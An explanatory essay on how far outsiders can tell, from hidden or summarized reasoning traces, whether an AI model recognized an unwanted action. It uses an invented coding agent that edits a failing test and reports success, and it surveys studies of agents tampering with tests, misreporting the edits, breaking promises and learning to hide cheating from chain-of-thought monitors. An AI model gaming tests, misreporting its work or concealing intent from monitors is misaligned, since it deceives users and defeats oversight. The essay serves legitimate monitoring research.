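# Hidden and summarized AI reasoning: what outsiders can show about what a model recognized

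## Reasoning traces and what it means for a model to recognize an unintended action

A reasoning model is a language model that writes text for itself before it answers or acts, whereas an ordinary language model starts its reply immediately. In this text, the model may restate the problem, try an approach, drop it and check a result. When it works as an agent, meaning that it can open files, run programs or browse the web, it also writes this kind of text between actions. GPT-5 Thinking, the example in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), works this way, as do current models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

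A reasoning trace is the text a model generates for itself, which research papers usually call the chain of thought. A raw trace is that text exactly as the model generated it. The largest closed-model developers now mostly withhold raw traces, so outside researchers, who have only the public product or programming interface, get a shorter summary or nothing. Losing access to the raw trace matters most when a model has done something nobody asked for and a researcher wants to know whether the model recognized that.

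People look in the trace first for evidence of what a model recognized, partly because of how developers train these models. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The reinforcement learning stage of training rewards a model for good final answers, but normally doesn't reward or penalize the trace. Training shapes the trace only through what it contributes to the answer, so a trace can contain things that training would remove from the answer, including an intention to misbehave.

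The other part of their argument concerns the transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers each time it produces a token. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom for further processing only if the model writes it as a token and reads it in again. Any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps therefore has to run through the trace, which serves as the model's working memory. This doesn't guarantee that a human can read the trace, but models learn language from human writing, and by default they use words in their traces much as people do.

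Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning traces before exploiting a flaw in a task. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, Guan, Wang and colleagues used one model to check the work of others for misbehaviour and other properties. This monitor did much better when it was given only the reasoning trace than when it was given only the actions and final answers.

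Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning from tasks on which it merely tends to do so. Noticing that a user would object to a shortcut is probably a task of the second kind, because it takes no long calculation. A model could therefore notice this without writing it down.

### An edited test

In an invented example, a user has a function that adds up the items on an invoice but stops one item early. A test gives it items of 10, 20 and 15 and expects 45. The function returns 30, so the test fails. The user asks a coding agent to fix the function. The agent opens the test file, changes 45 to 30, runs the tests and reports that all of them pass.

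The agent's raw trace might read like this:

> The loop leaves out the last item, so the total is 30, but the test expects 45. Rewriting the loop could break the discount code. The user wants the bug fixed, but I'll change the expected total to 30 so the test passes.

Or it might read like this:

> Test expects 45, function returns 30. Change the expected value to 30 and rerun. All tests pass. Done.

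We can call them the explicit trace and the silent trace. The edit, the passing tests and the report to the user are the same in both. Guan and colleagues give a similar real pair, from a coding task that no honest solution could pass. In one trace the model subverts the tests without mentioning any wrongdoing, and in the other it calls its own trick "arguably cheating".

Researchers provoke such behaviour on purpose. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) alters the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the specification, for instance by demanding that a function return 5 where the specification implies 4, so an agent can pass every test only by breaking a rule. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) applied the same idea to seven models and 20 small Python tasks. Each agent was told to implement the function according to its specification, that the task counted as accepted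 when all tests passed, and not to modify the test file. Two Claude models never cheated. The other five cheated in 467 episodes, mostly by writing the function to fit the wrong test, though in 27 episodes the agent edited the test file. After one such edit, Qwen3.7-Plus reported, "Also fixed a bug in test_solution.py."

### What counts as recognition

A model recognizes an unintended action if, when it acts, it represents the action as one the user or developer did not intend. This means that some state inside the model carries that information at the time. It does not imply that the model feels anything, and Ozer and Nti likewise decline to claim that their agents experience temptation or stress. Verbalization occurs when the model puts this recognition into words in the raw trace. Only the explicit trace contains a verbalization, so it remains open whether the agent behind the silent trace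 recognized anything.

A bad result can come from a plain mistake. Suppose the agent misreads the invoice specification and concludes that the total should leave out the last item because it is a deposit. It then corrects what it takes to be a faulty test. The user ends up with the same broken function, but the agent never represented the edit as unwanted.

Real cases often fall between error and recognition. In 97% of the cheating episodes that Ozer and Nti studied, the agent recognized in its reasoning that the test and the specification conflicted, but in only 34% did it call its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Both figures come from an exploratory analysis in which two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, labeled the episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the cheating agents, so it labeled its own episodes along with the rest, though without seeing model names.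 Some agents returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the true shares may be higher. An agent can notice the conflict without recognizing that the user would reject its way of resolving it. One DeepSeek agent reasoned that "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them", which is an interpretation of the instructions, though a convenient one. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence to the prompt saying that the specification takes priority if a test contradicts it, cheating fell to zero in 280 episodes. The five cheating models had earlier cheated in 88% of comparable episodes. Some of the original cheating may therefore have been an interpretation of ambiguous instructions, so the 97% figure cannot be treated as the share of agents that recognized an unintended action.

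Recognizing an unintended action also differs from being able to say afterwards that it was wrong. If the user later asks the invoice agent whether editing the test was right, it may well answer no, but the question raises a consideration that may have played no part in its work. When Ozer and Nti asked about shortcuts beforehand, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the shortcut in none of 200 written dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks. The comparison is rough because the dilemmas and the coding tasks were different, but it shows that a model can judge shortcuts correctly when asked and still take them.

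Awareness of being tested is different from recognizing that an action is unintended. Korbak and colleagues note that models sometimes know they are under evaluation and that this can affect how they behave. The invoice agent could suspect an exercise without considering what the user wants. It could even decide that the exercise rewards any route to a passing test, and so believe the edit is permitted. Or it could recognize that the user wants a working function while believing the job is real. Thinking about getting caught is also distinct from suspecting a test, since ordinary work has reviewers too. Ozer and Nti coded it separately and found it in 35% of cheating episodes. When they told the agents that a human auditor would review every file change, DeepSeek's agents considered detection in 53% of their cheating episodes, up from 18%, but cheated about as often as before.

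*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies models that make public promises in games and then break them. It used the models' reasoning traces to score 20,428 lies for awareness of deception on a five-level scale, and for most models the majority scored at the low end. The study concludes that models mostly break promises because they pursue the payoff without reflecting. That may be right, but a low score shows only that the model wrote little about deceiving anyone. A model that recognized the deception and left it out of its trace would get the same score.

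### From the model to an outsider's claim

An outsider who asserts that the invoice agent recognized the edit as unwanted depends on a chain with four links:

1. The model recognizes, as it edits the test, that the user wanted the function repaired.
2. The raw trace contains that recognition in words.
3. The displayed text, which is what the outsider actually gets, keeps those words or their sense.
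4. The reader, who may be a person or another model, codes the passage correctly.

Faithfulness concerns the second link, from what the model represents to what it writes. A reasoning summary affects the third link, because a separate model condenses the raw trace and may omit the sentence about what the user wants. If the explicit trace is summarized as "The agent updated the expected value and confirmed that the tests pass", an outsider cannot distinguish it from the silent one. If the developer returns no reasoning text, the third link is missing, but the first is unaffected. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who continued to reason after losing his speech. Without an external medium, an observer loses access to the reasoning.

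The fourth link can fail even when the earlier ones hold. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) draw a similar chain from a model's computation to a monitor's verdict. They asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade security analyses of computer code, giving the jurors the code, the raw trace, the final answer and the reference answer. The jurors' exact grades for one model's work were right 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. In one case the jury unanimously accepted a coherent account of a memory overflow that could not happen, because the functions involved all stop at the same character. Spotting a remark about the user's wishes is easier than grading a security analysis, and Ozer and Nti's two judges agreed well on whether the reasoning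 showed recognition of the conflict (a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though both could still have made the same error.

Evidence that a model recognized an unintended action can be lost at several steps, and the losses compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model verbalizes 90% of the unintended actions it recognizes, the displayed text keeps 90% of those verbalizations, and the reader catches 90% of the ones displayed. The outsider would then identify about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of the recognized actions, and the other 27% would look as if the model had not recognized them. Readers can also make the opposite error, for example by taking "this will pass" as a confession when the agent only meant that its repair would work.

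### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports what drove the model's answer or action. The explicit trace is unfaithful if the agent edited the test for a reason it never wrote down and the worry about the discount code had no influence on the edit.

Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can detect a given behaviour or motive. It depends on the reader as well as the text. Guan and colleagues give the example of a faithful output in French, which a monitor that knows no French cannot monitor.

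A trace can be readable without being faithful. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, examined a model's work on a competition geometry problem in which the model questioned itself twice, first about whether it had made an error in the problem setup and then about whether its error lay in the coordinates of point A. To measure each remark's effect, they cut the trace at successive steps, had the model continue many times from each cut, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The remark about the setup had no effect, while the remark about point A led the model to find a sign error and raised the chance of that answer from about 52% to about 94%, a difference that a reader could not have predicted from the wording.

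Showing that a model recognized an unintended action requires a little less than showing what drove it. A model that has written "the user wants the bug fixed" has that sentence in its input when it edits the test, so the information was available to it, whatever drove the edit. An explicit raw trace is therefore decent evidence of recognition even when its account of motive is doubtful. A trace that never mentions what the user wanted is harder to interpret. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate measures for legibility and coverage, roughly whether a reader can follow the text and whether it contains the relevant reasoning. The silent trace is fully legible, but if the agent did recognize that the edit was unwanted, the trace fails on coverage, and careful reading won't reveal the omission.

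OpenAI argues on its alignment blog that faithfulness is the wrong goal, because complete faithfulness is too strict a demand for a safety layer and hard or impossible to measure. For example, a model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it. OpenAI's argument seems right for a monitor whose job is to catch edited tests, because someone can check the monitor's results against the test file. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor had to distinguish answers that a false appeal to an expert had changed from answers that had stayed the same. It classified all 22 cases correctly, 11 of each kind, but so did a rule that looked only at the final answer. The trace added nothing to the detection, and its faithfulness remained unverified.

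Guan and colleagues build many of their evaluations around properties that the outcome can establish. For example, if a model passes every test on an impossible task, it must have subverted the tests. But the outcome can't show whether the model recognized that the subversion was unwanted. A researcher who concludes that the agent meant no harm because its trace never mentions this is relying on the trace being faithful, and needs separate evidence that it is. Most of the tests that could provide that evidence use the raw trace.

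## What developers show of a model's reasoning

A program that calls a model through a developer's API gets back a list of labeled blocks. The answer is in one kind of block, and any reasoning the developer returns is in another, usually before the answer. The reasoning block can contain the raw trace, a summary of it, or no readable text, and it can also contain an encrypted copy of the trace.

Suppose the invoice agent wrote the explicit trace. The responses below are invented and simplified, but they follow formats that OpenAI and Anthropic document. If the developer returns raw reasoning, the program receives the whole trace, which ends like this:

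```
type: "reasoning"
text: "... The user wants the bug fixed, but I'll change the expected
       total to 30 so the test passes."
```

If the developer returns a reasoning summary, the program might receive this:

```
type: "thinking"
thinking: "The function returns 30 where the test expects 45. I'm
           updating the expected total and rerunning the tests."
signature: "x8Fq2LmZ0vT..."
```

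If the developer omits the reasoning, the program receives the same block without the text:

```
type: "thinking"
thinking: ""
signature: "x8Fq2LmZ0vT..."
```

Anthropic puts an encrypted copy of the full reasoning trace in the signature field, whether or not it returns a summary, and OpenAI uses a field named `encrypted_content` for the same purpose. The user's program may have to send the whole conversation back with every request, so the encrypted copy is included for the developer's server to decrypt and put back into the model's input. After running the tests, the invoice agent can therefore still read its own remark that the user wanted the bug fixed, though the user has never seen that remark.

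### Practice in late 2026

Recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return no readable reasoning by default, and a user who asks for it gets a summary. OpenAI states in its developer guide that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens. It returns a summary only on request, and an organization may have to verify itself with OpenAI before it can get summaries from the latest models. Anthropic states in *Thinking*, its developer guide for Claude, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." According to *Gemini thinking*, Google bills for the full reasoning but outputs only the summary, and only when the user has enabled summaries.

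Open-weight models are different because anyone can download and run them. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI tells people who run its open-weight gpt-oss models how to return the raw reasoning, with room for a summary beside it. It recommends the raw reasoning for safety research but advises against showing it to end users. DeepSeek's R1 displays its full reasoning, according to the news report *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025).

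| Developer and models | Readable reasoning by default | Most a user can get | Encrypted copy | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models | None | Summary, sometimes after verification | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the conversation | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and later, including all Claude 5 models | None | Summary | Yes | November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Summary | Summary | Yes | November 2026 |
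| Google, Gemini 2.5 and 3 series | None | Summary | Yes | June 2026 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (open weights) | Raw trace | Raw trace | Not needed | Undated |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Raw trace | Raw trace | Not needed | February 2025 (news report) |

Google's entry probably applies to somewhat newer models too. *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese edition of Google's guide, includes examples for Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes the same setting for turning summaries off.

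A researcher who runs an agent on default settings and later finds that it edited a test will usually have no summary of its reasoning to check, because nobody requested one when the agent ran. Anthropic says that omitting the summary lets the answer start sooner, but it still charges for the hidden reasoning.

### Reading what arrives

Even when the reasoning block is empty, all three developers report how many tokens the model used for reasoning. In Google's example, a small puzzle about three people and three colored houses, the model used 297 tokens for reasoning and 171 for the answer. An outsider can therefore learn that the invoice agent reasoned at length before it edited the test, but not what it reasoned about. Anthropic returns no reasoning block when a model skips reasoning on a simple request, so an empty block there means something different from a missing one. A Google block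 without a summary is harder to interpret, because summaries may be off, the model may have reasoned too little to summarize, or the content may have been an image.

A summary can be mistaken for the model's own words. Both OpenAI and Anthropic give example summaries written in the first person. OpenAI's example request asks for the capital of France, and the summary mentions adding "just a hint of that charm" before deciding on a direct answer. It reads like someone thinking aloud, but it may not contain a single sentence from the trace. Anthropic returns its summary in a field named `thinking`. The model that did the reasoning never receives the summary. If a summary of the invoice run contained the words "the user wants a real fix", a reader couldn't assume that the agent had those exact words in its context when it edited the test.

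Summaries also differ from one Claude model to the next. On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the returned text are more detailed than the rest, while Claude Mythos Preview summarizes from the first token. A researcher who counts admissions across Claude versions could therefore mistake a drop caused by the summarizer for a change in the models. OpenAI mentions in its advice on gpt-oss that the summarizing model in its own products also reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content.

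Anthropic's newer models can also write progress updates between tool calls, which tell the person watching the agent what the model has just found and what it will do next. Each update arrives in its own reasoning block, and if the user has asked for summaries, nothing in the response distinguishes it from a summary of reasoning. If the invoice agent sent the update "The expected total was wrong; correcting it now," a reader who mistook it for reasoning would conclude that the agent sincerely believed the test was faulty, when the note was part of what it told the user. A different setting, still in beta, returns only the progress updates and leaves the other reasoning blocks empty. Running the same task many times under each setting would give a rough idea of how much of the visible text is progress updates, though each run produces new text.

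Asking the model to write its reasoning in the answer does not reliably get around the summary. Anthropic warns that on six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the interface might refuse requests that try to elicit the model's internal reasoning in the response. It has a refusal category for these cases, `reasoning_extraction`. A researcher who asks the invoice agent to repeat what it thought before changing the total is making a similar request. Anthropic does not say how often such requests are refused.

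### How summaries replaced raw traces

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it printed sample reasoning traces for several hard problems but told users that they would see only a model-written summary. Its reasons for hiding the full trace included competition and the wish to monitor a trace that no one had trained to look acceptable. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages and said it tried to make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. This helps a user who wants the working behind a proof, but it is much less useful to one who wants to know how an agent regarded a shortcut it took.

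DeepSeek then showed R1's full reasoning trace. In February 2025, OpenAI began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text. OpenAI's earlier summaries had sometimes been wrong, according to *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process*.

Anthropic went further that same month, announcing in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would see the model's thought process "in raw form". It called this a research preview, encrypted the rare passages it judged potentially harmful, and promised to weigh the pros and cons again for later models. In a footnote, it suggested a compromise in which it would train a model to be truthful when asked about its internal thoughts but not to reveal them by default. If such training worked, a researcher could ask the invoice agent directly what it had recognized, but would still need the raw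 trace to check that the training had worked.

Google also showed raw thoughts in AI Studio, its web workbench for developers, until it replaced them with summaries in May 2025. Developers objected that they could no longer see where a prompt went wrong. Logan Kilpatrick, who ran the AI Studio product, replied that the value of raw thoughts was clear and that Google could explore bringing them back to AI Studio. A year later, Google's interface still returned only summaries.

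Anthropic released Claude 4 on 22 May 2025. In *Introducing Claude 4*, it said that a smaller model would condense long thought processes, and that this was needed only about 5% of the time because most were short enough to show in full. But the technical documentation, which the developer Simon Willison quoted that day, described the returned text simply as a summary of the full thinking.

The 5% is the share of thought processes that were summarized, and these were the longest ones. If they were, hypothetically, 20 times as long as the rest, they would hold about half of all the reasoning text. They probably include many runs in which agents work through many files, where someone may want to know why a test changed. Still, if the announcement was accurate, an outsider in mid-2025 could read most of Claude 4's traces in full. By late 2026 Anthropic described the visible text as never raw,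 and from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview onwards it omitted even the summary unless the user asked for it.

### Full traces by commercial arrangement

Anthropic at first offered access to raw reasoning as well as summaries. Its Claude 4 announcement invited users who needed raw traces for advanced prompt engineering to contact its sales team about a "Developer Mode". The October 2025 edition of *Extended thinking* still told customers who needed full output "in rare cases" to contact sales. By September 2026, *Extended thinking* no longer included the offer, and Anthropic's current guide doesn't mention one either. Anthropic may still make private agreements, but researchers can no longer rely on a publicly advertised offer.

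Buying Claude from another company doesn't give a customer more of its reasoning. *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lists the same change for the Claude models that AWS resells: Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full thinking, while Claude 4 returns a summary with the full text encrypted. OpenAI's verification gives an organization access only to summaries. Developers give raw traces to some selected evaluators, but ordinary customers cannot buy that access as a listed product.

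### Encrypted reasoning and the conversation around it

Outsiders can't read encrypted reasoning, but for some time they could experiment with it. Because the user's program sends the history back with each request, users could change an earlier message, leave the encrypted block in place, and see how the model continued. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted this on their newest models. Both said the main reason was to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic explains in its support notice *Preserved thinking* that users could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before an encrypted block. The restriction therefore also blocks this unauthorized access to the raw reasoning.

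Anthropic's interface now checks that the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the list of tools and every earlier message are the same as when the model produced the reasoning. If any of them has changed, the interface rejects the request, unless the user has chosen to have the affected reasoning dropped instead. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026.

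Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains which changes break the link. Adding a message at the end does not break it, nor does changing a setting such as the maximum length of the answer. Editing, reordering or deleting any earlier message invalidates the reasoning that follows it, as does changing the system prompt or a tool. The same happens if the contents of a linked image change between requests.

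OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2. If the user inserts or edits anything before a reasoning item, the interface removes the item and gives the reason in the response. Deleting a whole item without changing the others does not by itself trigger the removal, so OpenAI's rule is looser than Anthropic's about deletions. Google requires users who manage their own history to send reasoning blocks back exactly as they received them. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models return an error if a block is missing when the model calls a function.

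These rules also stop researchers from changing the context around a trace. Suppose the invoice agent has read the test file, reasoned about it, and is about to act. A researcher wants to know whether the same reasoning would have led to the same edit if the user had asked for "a green test suite" instead of a repaired function. The obvious test is to keep the reasoning and rewrite the user's opening request, but on Claude Fable 5.2 the interface would now reject the altered conversation or discard the reasoning. If it discards the reasoning, any difference in behavior could come from the new wording or from the loss of the earlier thoughts. The researcher cannot edit the trace instead, because it is encrypted and, where Anthropic omits the readable text, the server ignores anything a user writes into the empty field.

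A researcher can still run the whole task again under a different prompt, as Ozer and Nti did when they added a sentence giving the specification priority, but the model then writes a new trace. A researcher can also return to the same point several times and append a different message each time, such as a reminder that the user cares about the function. That shows how the agent responds to a reminder after it has reasoned, but not what it would have done if an earlier instruction had been different. On OpenAI's models, a researcher might also be able to delete an earlier message, such as a warning about an auditor, and keep the reasoning that came after it.

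Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier context has legitimate uses and offers alternatives for common cases, such as adding instructions or withdrawing a tool partway through a session. These alternatives are designed for products that trim or update long conversations. None lets a researcher change the text the model received before it reasoned.

The developers also tie encrypted reasoning to whoever produced it. On Claude Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a reasoning block, or one linked to it, can use it. Anthropic cites privacy as another reason for this, since people can share a transcript without noticing private information in a trace they can't read. OpenAI removes reasoning that moves between organizations, and starting with GPT-6.2 it also removes reasoning when a customer changes the identifier it supplies for its end user. Both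 companies limit which of their other models can read a block, so a researcher generally can't give one model's reasoning to a weaker model to see whether the weaker model makes the same edit.

The account rule hinders replication most. If a team publishes the invoice agent's full transcript, including the encrypted blocks, a second team can read the visible messages and rerun the task from the beginning, but it can't continue the original run with the original reasoning. On Anthropic's models, the request would succeed but the reasoning would be dropped without warning, so the second team might not notice that it was testing something else. Accounts opened before 31 August 2026 are also exempt from the conversation check on Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so a group with an older account may be able to run experiments on those models that a group without one cannot.

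## Why developers withhold the raw reasoning

Developers now defend their rules on encrypted reasoning mainly as protection against distillation. When OpenAI first hid a model's raw trace, in September 2024, it cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace for bad behaviour, but its o1 announcement explained only the monitoring. Developers have since said more about the other two reasons and added concerns about harmful and private content.

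A reason that justifies withholding raw traces from the general public may not justify withholding them from a researcher who wants to read a few hundred, so each case needs its own justification.

### Distillation

A trace can contain steps that the final answer leaves out, and those steps make good training data. A competitor who collects enough of them can build a model with similar abilities more cheaply than by developing them itself. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, adds the safety argument that the copy does not inherit the original's safeguards. A model trained on OpenAI's help with ordinary coding and defensive security work might assist with a cyberattack that OpenAI's own model would refuse.

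Developers have reported large-scale attempts to copy their models. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI described a campaign aimed specifically at its hidden reasoning, in which over 4,000 users sent 16,000 extraction requests over two days in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of that campaign but did not say how many requests succeeded. Moonshot has denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

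Even when a developer hides the raw trace, a rival still has the answers, the summaries and the record of tool use. To test how much the exact trace adds, OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw what an ordinary user sees, including reasoning summaries, and the other saw the exact traces. After a first round of training to imitate the examples, the copy with exact traces usually did better, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After further training, it did better only when it could use the most computation tested, and the copy trained on summaries did better with less.

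OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That conclusion seems fair for a rival with plenty of computing power, but the same result means that a summary gives someone copying the model much of what the raw trace would. The study is also internal, so nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check it.

Some researchers are working on an alternative to hiding the reasoning. Choraria, Savani and Varshney (2026) describe methods that "poison" reasoning traces, altering them so that a student model trained on them learns less while the original model performs as well as before. The altered traces might suit a customer who wants to check a calculation, but they would be less useful to a researcher studying the invoice agent, because the method changes the wording the researcher wants to examine.

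Others do not see distillation as a wrong to prevent. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta releases open-weight models, called it "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?*. He also warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage.

Even if distillation is a serious threat, it takes many model outputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, calls reasoning traces a prime target in *Adversarial Distillation* and notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains. Anthropic's 16 million exchanges are more than 30,000 times the 467 cheating episodes that Ozer and Nti analyzed. A study of whether coding agents recognize that an edit is unwanted needs only hundreds of traces, perhaps thousands.

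A cap on each account would not separate the two uses, however, because 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each, roughly what one researcher might want. A developer would have to know who is asking. OpenAI already verifies some organizations before it gives them summaries, and it could add a quota and a contract against training to that check. A rival might still learn something from a small set of well-chosen traces, and a researcher's copy could leak. These risks justify limiting and securing access, but not refusing everyone.

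### Harmful and private content

A model may write something in its trace that its developer would never let it say to a user. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI researchers whose study of monitoring appears below, give the example of a user asking for help making a dangerous chemical. The model might write out facts about the substance while deciding whether to refuse, and a user who saw the trace would get those facts along with the refusal. Anthropic warned in February 2025, when it was about to show raw traces, that malicious users could study them to devise better ways around its safeguards.

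When Anthropic encrypted only the harmful passages, the model could still use them to work out its answer. So the dangerous-chemical argument justifies hiding some passages, provided the developer can find them reliably. Selective encryption helps less against users trying to get around the safeguards, because they could learn from a harmless passage in which the model weighs whether to comply. Anthropic accepted that risk with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but expected it to grow with more capable models.

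Very little of this applies to a researcher studying an edited invoice test, because the trace is about discounts and totals. Researchers who study dangerous requests can work under the same restrictions as the developer's own staff.

Raw reasoning can expose private information. Raymond (2026), in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意*, reports that security researchers found a way to read encrypted reasoning and tried it on 6,708 agent logs and similar records that people had published online. They recovered 315,320 blocks of reasoning. In the logs of real users, they found 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 24 access tokens, among other credentials. Some users had deleted the secrets from the ordinary conversation without knowing that copies remained in the reasoning.

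This is a good reason to keep a trace from strangers, but a poor one for keeping it from the person whose task produced it. If those users had been able to read the reasoning, they could have removed the passwords before publishing. Someone who runs the invoice agent on their own files already has whatever private data the trace contains. When a company builds a product on the model and puts confidential instructions in the prompt, showing customers the trace might expose those instructions, but the company could choose not to pass the trace on.

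### Speed and user experience

In 2024, OpenAI did not explain why hiding the trace would improve the user experience. It gave more detail in February 2025, when it began to show more of o3-mini's reasoning. A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* described an additional step in which the model reviews the raw trace, removes unsafe content and simplifies complicated ideas. This step also lets people who don't speak English read the reasoning in their own language.

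Anthropic expected some users to find the raw reasoning frustrating. The reasoning sounded more detached than Claude's answers because Anthropic had not applied its usual character training to it, and it sometimes contained wrong or half-formed ideas. Anthropic had left it that way so that the model could think whatever it needed to.

These reasons support making a summary the default, and they probably hold for most customers. They do not explain why a developer should refuse a user who has read the warnings and still asks for the raw text. Speed is an even weaker reason to withhold it. A developer can start the answer sooner by skipping the summary, but showing the raw trace would not bring back that delay, because the trace exists before it is summarized. None of these reasons counts against giving researchers access, or even against offering everyone the option in the settings.

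### Keeping the trace honest

OpenAI's argument about monitoring is the most interesting one, because it presents hiding the trace as a way of protecting the evidence it contains. We can set it out like this:

1. A trace is informative about a model's intentions only if the developer has not trained it to look acceptable.
2. If the public can read the trace, the developer will come under pressure to train it to look acceptable.
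3. So the developer should hide the trace from the public and keep it for monitoring.

In 2024 OpenAI wrote that a monitored model "must have freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form". OpenAI therefore could not train the raw reasoning to comply with policy or follow user preferences, and it did not want to show users reasoning without that training.

For example, suppose users of the invoice agent read "I'll change the expected total to 30 so the test passes" and complain, and the developer responds by training the model not to write such sentences. The model might stop editing tests. Or it might keep editing them without saying so in its reasoning, which would end the complaints and remove the evidence.

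OpenAI's training complicates the argument a little. The same announcement reported that teaching o1 the company's safety rules, and how to reason about them, made it safer, which sounds like training policy into the trace. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI taught the model to consider the rules but did not penalize it for writing thoughts that broke them. Even so, Baker and colleagues later named training on examples of good reasoning as one of the subtler influences that might make traces less informative.

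#### What happened when OpenAI penalized bad thoughts

The best evidence for the first premise comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025), which studied one of OpenAI's most advanced models during training. The model worked as a coding agent and received a reward when its code passed a set of tests. It found two ways to get the reward without doing the work. It could exit the program before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the testing software skip them. These methods then spread to nearly all the training tasks.

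Both tricks leave recognizable text in the code, so the researchers could find them afterwards with a simple search and use the results as an answer key. They then compared two monitors, both running on GPT-4o, an older and weaker model. One read only the agent's actions and outputs, and the other also read its reasoning trace. The table shows the share of instances of each trick that each monitor caught.

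| Trick | Actions and outputs only | Reasoning trace as well |
|---|---|---|
| Exiting early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both together | 60% | 95% |

The monitor that read the trace raised slightly more apparent false alarms. About 77% of its flags matched one of the two tricks, compared with 81% for the other monitor. But both monitors were looking for any kind of cheating, and some of the remaining flags were probably correct. The monitor that read the trace also caught rarer tricks that worked only on particular tasks, such as reading the expected values out of the test files.

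The second experiment tested what would happen if OpenAI used the monitor to penalize the model. The researchers gave a less advanced agent code with failing tests. They told it not to change the tests but left it able to. They could then detect cheating by undoing any changes to the tests and checking whether the code still passed. One version of the agent received a reward for passing, while the other also had to avoid triggering a GPT-4o monitor that read its reasoning trace.

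The agent rewarded only for passing learned to cheat more and more, but it did so openly, and about halfway through training the monitor was catching nearly all of its cheating. The penalized agent cheated less and solved more tasks properly, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) includes an example similar to the invoice case. A test expected a counter to be 0. In its trace, the penalized agent considered where the program might be increasing the counter by mistake and ended by proposing a repair, "or test adapted to behavior". It then replaced the line that checked the counter with a command that does nothing and a comment about "adjusting expectation". A person reading only the trace would see an ordinary attempt at debugging.

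The researchers also tried using the monitor only as a filter, discarding flagged attempts and letting the agent try up to 32 times. Midway through training, the agent trained without a penalty often failed to produce an attempt the monitor accepted, because it kept stating that it would cheat. The penalized agent could always get an attempt accepted, but from about a quarter of the way into training, a growing share of its accepted attempts were cheats.

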